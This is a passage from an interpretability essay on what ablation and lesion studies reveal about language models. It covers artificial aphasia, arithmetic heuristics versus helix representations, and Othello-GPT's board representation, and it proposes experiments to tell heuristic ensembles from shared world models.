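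The intact models scored between 94 and 95 on this test, and any score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. A model could therefore fall below that cutoff after very slight damage, so the diagnosis alone means little.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) doubted that damaged models resemble patients with aphasia. They lesioned five models with about 1 billion weights each, setting 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one part of one layer to zero. Another language model checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. All the symptoms they tested for appeared, but mostly in different proportions from those in 5,000 samples of patients' speech.

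Roll and colleagues found that damage to MLP layers and damage to attention layers caused symptoms at similar rates but of different kinds. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of outputs after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Outputs were more often off topic, repetitive or vague after MLP damage, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and the form of words.

Model size mattered too. Ablating a single layer of a model with 7 billion weights caused no detectable symptoms, so testing one layer at a time would have made the model seem almost immune to damage. Damaging several layers together did cause symptoms, but only in some parts of the layers. Setting a quarter of the weights to zero in one part of the MLP layers made the model repeat itself in 41% of outputs, while the same damage to one part of the attention layers did so in only 2%.

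The most targeted of these studies is *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*. It ablates each attention head alone and uses a trained classifier to rank the heads by how much the damaged model's story resembles the speech of a chosen group of patients. It then ablates heads together in that order until the classifier gives the chosen group a probability above 50%, and restores any heads whose ablation turns out to be unnecessary.

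The head-by-head method succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. In the other four, the model produced garbled text that the classifier did not label as human speech. A method that chose weights by their importance for predicting healthy speech succeeded in only two combinations.

Restoring any one head in the final set brings the probability back to 50% or below. This threshold comes from the search and the classifier's cutoff, so it isn't evidence that the model's language ability has a natural breaking point. The heads also may not form a language module, because the effects of these lesions often failed to carry over to other tasks.

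### Noise and zeros

How a model is damaged can matter as much as which part is damaged. Before their main experiment, Yang and colleagues compared noise with two ways of silencing units completely, which they called ablation and zeroing. They repeated each method with several random choices of units and counted how many of 81 patients the damaged models could match in at least six categories.

| Method | Random choices of units | Patients matched, average | Range |
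|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 99.9% | 74–81 |
| Ablation | 6 | 84.6% | 60–76 |
| Zeroing | 9 | 91.1% | 48–81 |

Results varied much less between choices of units with noise than with ablation or zeroing. Yang and colleagues put this variation, as a percentage of the average, at 5.3% for noise, 9.5% for ablation and 23.6% for zeroing. Recalculating from their averages and standard deviations gives about 5%, 8% and 19% respectively. These figures describe how many patients the models matched, so they don't directly show how much naming accuracy varied.

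A plausible reason for the difference is that the noise has a mean of zero, so a damaged weight keeps its original value on average, and a critical unit will often still pass on part of its signal. Setting a unit to zero removes its whole signal, so results depend heavily on whether the randomly chosen units include a critical one.

Yang and colleagues took the steadiness under noise to suggest that the effects of damage are distributed across the network, and the variation under zeroing to suggest that some units are critical and others redundant. But both results came from the same trained model, and the method of damage can't have changed how that model stores information. Testing only with noise would have made the model look distributed, while testing only with zeroing would have made it seem to depend on a few special units.

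## Would a collection of heuristics also degrade smoothly?

A collection of heuristics would also degrade smoothly under random ablation, and its accuracy curve can be identical to that of a distributed memory. How fast accuracy falls depends on how many rules apply to each input and how the model combines them.

### Redundant rules and voting rules

Suppose that *r* rules apply to each input, that any one of them is enough to produce the right answer, and that random ablation removes a fraction *f* of a large number of rules. As with spare copies, the model fails on an input only when all *r* of its rules are gone, so its expected accuracy is

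1 − fʳ.

If each input has one rule, removing 30% of the rules leaves 70% accuracy. If each input has three rules, removing 30% leaves 97% accuracy, and removing 80% leaves 49%.

Rules can also vote. Suppose *K* rules answer a yes-or-no question, each rule is right 60% of the time independently of the others, and the model gives the majority's answer. Ablation leaves *n* = (1 − *f*)*K* rules. On average 0.6*n* of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(0.24*n*), and a majority needs more than 0.5*n*. The average is therefore above a tie by

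0.1n / √(0.24n) = 0.204 √((1 − f)K)

standard deviations, and the model's accuracy is roughly the area of the normal curve below that value.

| Rules left | Standard deviations above a tie | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2.05 | 98% |
| 51 | 1.46 | 93% |
| 11 | 0.68 | 75% |

A model that starts with 101 rules can lose half of them at a cost of about five percentage points.

The formula has the same form as the one for superposed storage, where a shared memory with *N* inputs and *P* unrelated items had a signal-to-noise ratio of √((1 − *f*)*N* / (*P* − 1)). Since 0.204 is 1/√24, a vote among 101 rules has the same degradation curve as a shared memory with 101 inputs and 25 stored items. An experimenter who plotted average accuracy against random damage could not tell the two systems apart, even though each part of the vote is a separate rule and each part of the memory holds a little of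 every item.

Real rules probably share some mistakes, because the model learned them all from the same data. If the errors of any two rules have a correlation of 0.1, the accuracies in the table become roughly 73%, 72% and 68%. The model starts out less accurate but loses less accuracy, so a very flat curve can come from rules that largely repeat one another.

### When the effects of ablation add up

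Checking whether the effects of ablations add up is not clearly a better test for separate rules, because the result depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose one rule adds 2 points to the right answer's score, another adds 3, and the right answer leads its nearest rival by 4. If later layers don't react, ablating both rules lowers the score by 5, the sum of the separate effects. But the effects on accuracy don't add up, because the model still answers correctly after losing either rule and fails only after losing both.

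When rules vote, the effects of removing them therefore don't add up in accuracy, even when they do in the score. In the vote among 101 rules, removing the first two lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. At that rate, removing 90 would lower it by 4.5 points, but the actual drop is 23. Effects on accuracy do add up when each input depends on a single rule. If one rule handles 3% of inputs and another handles a different 5%, removing both lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points.

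Additive scores wouldn't rule out superposed storage either. In the one-pass shared memory, the total is the sum of one term per input unit, so removing several units changes it by exactly the sum of their terms.

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses additivity to predict the effects of ablation. For each example, its method, COAR, ablates many random subsets of a model's parts and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from the set of missing parts. According to *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026), COAR can predict the effects of ablation accurately, but many methods of this kind assume additive effects and need extra terms to detect joint effects.

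Random ablation can easily miss joint effects because it seldom removes all the parts that can stand in for one another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The intact model preferred the right name by a margin of 2.57. Ablating the three main name-copying heads one at a time reduced this margin by a total of 0.30, and ablating them together reduced it by 0.28, because backup heads were still available. The effects therefore looked additive, but removing the main heads and the backups together had a strongly non-additive effect. Removing a random set of the same number of heads still had roughly additive effects.

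*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found two opposite kinds of interaction within a single task. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In two of the six pairs formed by the model's first four MLP layers, the layers overlapped, so each mattered more once the other was removed. In the other four pairs, each layer mattered less once the other was removed, as happens when one step depends on another. If the layers had added independent votes to the score, neither effect would have appeared.

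### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of each model mattered, they used *activation patching*, which copies a part's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the answer changes.

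In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. The model needed only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers to do arithmetic correctly. Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's last digit, its remainder after division, or two equal operands. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little.

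A program then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fitted each pattern, and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched some pattern. This test is demanding for a pattern such as a narrow range of results, but weak for "the first number is even", because a neuron unrelated to even numbers would already overlap with that pattern by about 50%.

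The ablations provide better evidence. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set all its neurons to zero and tested 100 prompts that fitted the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from 95% on the prompts that fitted, and by less on the others. The researchers attributed the remaining accuracy partly to neurons that don't respond to every prompt they should, and partly to other heuristics that support the same answer.

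For each prompt, they also ablated the neurons whose heuristics applied to it. This lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia, ablating 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. These results show that the heuristics help predict *which* prompts will fail, which a smooth curve does not show.

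The heuristics explain the intact model's own mistakes less well. When the researchers compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong, the ones it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors probably don't come from too few heuristics applying. However, the relevant neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than on the prompts the model got right.

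### Arithmetic with one code for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, two of which were also used in the previous study. They concluded that the models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and the others place it on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

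On such circles, adding a number means rotating by its angle. Each step on the circle with period 10 is 36°, so 7 sits at 252° and 8 at 288°. Their angles add up to 540°, or one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 100 and the straight coordinate help determine the size of the sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. Replacing a number's activity in GPT-J with the activity from another run could raise the right answer's score by 8.34 points. Patching in only the point predicted by their helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Ablating the helix directions did about as much harm as removing the number's whole vector. Later MLP layers seemed to build a helix for the sum and convert it into an answer.

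The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest, because neurons that look like narrow rules may all use one shared code. A neuron tuned to one point on the circle with period 10 would respond to every number with the same last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit-pattern heuristic. A neuron tuned to the circle with period 2 would look like a rule for even numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of these periods to the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, and the fitted values gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones.

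The evidence for the helix is also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size on three of five other numerical tasks. They acknowledged that rotation could be "one method of an ensemble", and found weaker evidence for it in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

More recent work supports reuse in that model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made an addition prompt produce the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than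 60% of the time. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons fell into clusters, each responsible for one period.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that three Llama models used many of the same heuristic neurons for symbolic sums, Python code and word problems. The researchers also copied these neurons' activity from a run that solved a problem in one format into a run that failed it in another. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activity presumably already contained the answer, so the result is better evidence of where the model can find an answer than of why it failed.

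Naganna and colleagues describe the neurons they studied as a bag of heuristics, but a mechanism that works across symbols, code and prose is not very narrow. The labels may also be approximate, since only 31% of the shared neurons received exactly the same classification in all three formats.

The answer may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition and found that several strategies work when each number is a single token. The representation a model learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

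### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, trained on lists of random legal moves. It predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy, although its input never includes the board.

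Researchers look for a representation of the board inside OthelloGPT with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to recover a fact from a model's activity. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) showed that only nonlinear probes could recover the contents of the squares with high accuracy. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount how later researchers got linear probes to work by labelling the discs differently. Linear probes had made errors on more than 20% of squares when classifying discs as black or white, but they were over 99% accurate when classifying discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

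The model also uses this record. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) changed the model's activity along the probes' directions and reported near-perfect results, with the model predicting only moves that were legal on the altered board.

None of this explains how the model works out the board from a list of moves. Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied this in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report on the forum LessWrong. They found, for example, that if a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, early layers mark three squares in that row as that player's. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. Their best guess was that the model combines many such rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm.

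So Othello-GPT may be both a heuristic ensemble and have a world model, because the heuristics could produce its record of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this more plausible by finding that linear probes succeed even in a one-layer version, which cannot update the board move by move through a long game.

Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that detect board patterns almost perfectly. Each responds to one or more of the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%.

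These neurons are narrow, but calling them heuristics is odd. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square, and a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present. A model with a perfect detector for every pattern would be applying the complete rule. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar point about programs. A program that checks every square in a loop looks like an algorithm, but the same checks run in parallel look like many unrelated local computations. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the checks. One rule, applied to every square and direction, does generate all of Othello's patterns.

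Another reply is that a more orderly method may not be available to a transformer. Its finished record of an earlier position appears only in its later layers, so it cannot use that record when it begins to compute the next position. The architecture may therefore cause some of the reliance on shortcuts.

The Sudoku model in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) also combines a shared record with narrow detectors. Probes could recover perfectly which digits were already present in each row, column and box. When the researchers altered this record to mark a digit as already present, the model's first choice changed in 99% of cases. In the last MLP layer, individual neurons each detected when one particular cell had only one possible digit.

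Ablating more of these detectors at random would presumably leave the model unable to fill in a few more cells each time, so its accuracy would fall smoothly. The model would still have a world model, because the detectors only respond to its record of the grid. Erasing the record itself should disrupt many cells at once. In Othello-GPT, Singh and colleagues erased the directions that their linear probes used to recover the board at the end of layer 5. New probes trained on the remaining activity did no better than chance, so that layer had no second linear copy of the record.

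A model's errors, like a smooth degradation curve, can mislead us about how it represents information. TaxiGPT, a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, makes navigation mistakes that others had taken as evidence of an incoherent map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) found that the model does represent streets and intersections and track its position. The paper traced the model's failures to interference between intersections stored in superposition, the same kind of noise that limits a shared memory.

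### Looking at single inputs

Voting rules and shared storage can produce the same average curve, so a researcher needs to know which inputs fail together to tell them apart. Suppose each input depends on one rule and each trial ablates a random 30% of the rules. Two inputs that depend on the same rule fail together in 30% of trials, compared with only 9% for two inputs that depend on different rules. After many trials, the researcher could group the inputs by which ones fail together. If each group fitted a narrow condition, such as a first number between 100 and 150, that would be evidence for heuristics. In a shared code, inputs with similar patterns should tend to fail together, with no sharp boundaries between groups.

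Nikankin and colleagues did part of this when they compared prompts that fitted a heuristic with prompts that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fitted fell by 29 points, but the model still answered most of them correctly. On their account, the prompts it got wrong should have had the least support from other heuristics, and a prompt-by-prompt analysis could check this. COAR already collects suitable data because it runs many random ablations on each example.

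The wrong answers could also be informative, as they were with the connectionists' damaged networks. Removing a rule for even numbers should harm problems that contain even numbers, whereas removing the part of a shared code that distinguishes odd from even should affect all problems alike, and might make the model answer 13 or 15 to 6 + 8. The clusters that Feucht and colleagues found, one for each period, are natural targets for this test.

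Accuracy on rare inputs should be measured separately. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on Othello games with different sets of rules. The models shared one representation of the board across the rule sets, and a small separate feature determined which rules applied when they conflicted. Ablating that feature might hardly change average accuracy, because the rule sets agree on so many inputs, but it could ruin accuracy on the inputs where they conflict.

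### Removing the cue first

Lashley's blind rats lost their maze habit when he removed their visual cortex, so the visual cortex must have done more than process sight. The equivalent test for a transformer is to find the cue that a component seems to respond to, choose inputs without that cue, and then ablate the component. If the component is a narrow heuristic, ablating it should not hurt performance on those inputs. If performance still drops, the component does something else as well.

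When a neuron's cue is absent, its activity is usually near zero, so ablating the neuron by setting that activity to zero changes little. Replacing the activity with an average would add a false signal and could make a neuron that serves only one heuristic appear to have a second function.

Singh and colleagues come closest to Lashley's design. They first trained decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. Trees explained at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square where a player can move, they then picked two patterns that make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons associated with one pattern to zero and tested positions with only that pattern or only the other.

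| Effect on the move's prediction | Neurons' own pattern present | Only the other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

These figures cover 48 of the 60 playable squares. The researchers left out the 12 near the centre of the board after finding weaker results there. With all 60 included, the falls in score were 1.61 and 0.72.

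The neurons clearly mattered more when their own pattern was present, as the heuristics account predicts. But ablating them still did more than a third as much damage to the score when that pattern was absent. Lin and colleagues found that one neuron often detects several patterns that make the same move legal, so a neuron chosen for its diagonal pattern could also respond to the row. That would explain the remaining damage more simply than a more general function, which Lashley might have inferred. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to test positions that contain none of the patterns a neuron responds to.

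Naganna and colleagues' experiment can be seen as another version of this design, with the format as the cue. If a neuron served only symbolic sums, ablating it should not affect word problems. Ablating the neurons shared by all three formats quickly harmed arithmetic in each, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. That result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had selected neurons that ranked highly in every format. The overlap is better evidence for a common mechanism, since it was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined as the researchers included less important ones.

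### Damaging a network of known design

Wood lesioned a memory model whose storage rule he already knew, so he could see which conclusions about it would be wrong. A similar test for transformers would need at least two models that perform the same task equally well, one built from separate rules and one built around a shared record. Researchers would apply the same ablations to both and to an ordinary trained model. If the trained model degraded like the rule-based one and not the other, that would favour heuristics. If all three had the same degradation curve, it could not be used to tell heuristics from a shared record, just as it cannot be used to tell the vote among 101 rules from the memory with 25 items.

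Tools for building such models exist. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. Lin and colleagues planned to reimplement Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they had found. But Nikankin and colleagues, like Singh and colleagues, compared their targeted ablations with other ablations of the same model. Neither comparison shows how a transformer of known design would respond to ablation.

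A compiled model might be a poor standard of comparison if it lacked the backups and interference that training can produce. Singh and colleagues also tried a compromise, replacing the rule-based neurons in a trained Othello-GPT with the outputs of their decision trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. The replaced parts follow rules the researchers wrote down, while the rest of the trained network is unchanged. Ablating those parts, first at random and then rule by rule, would show how losing known rules affects a trained transformer.
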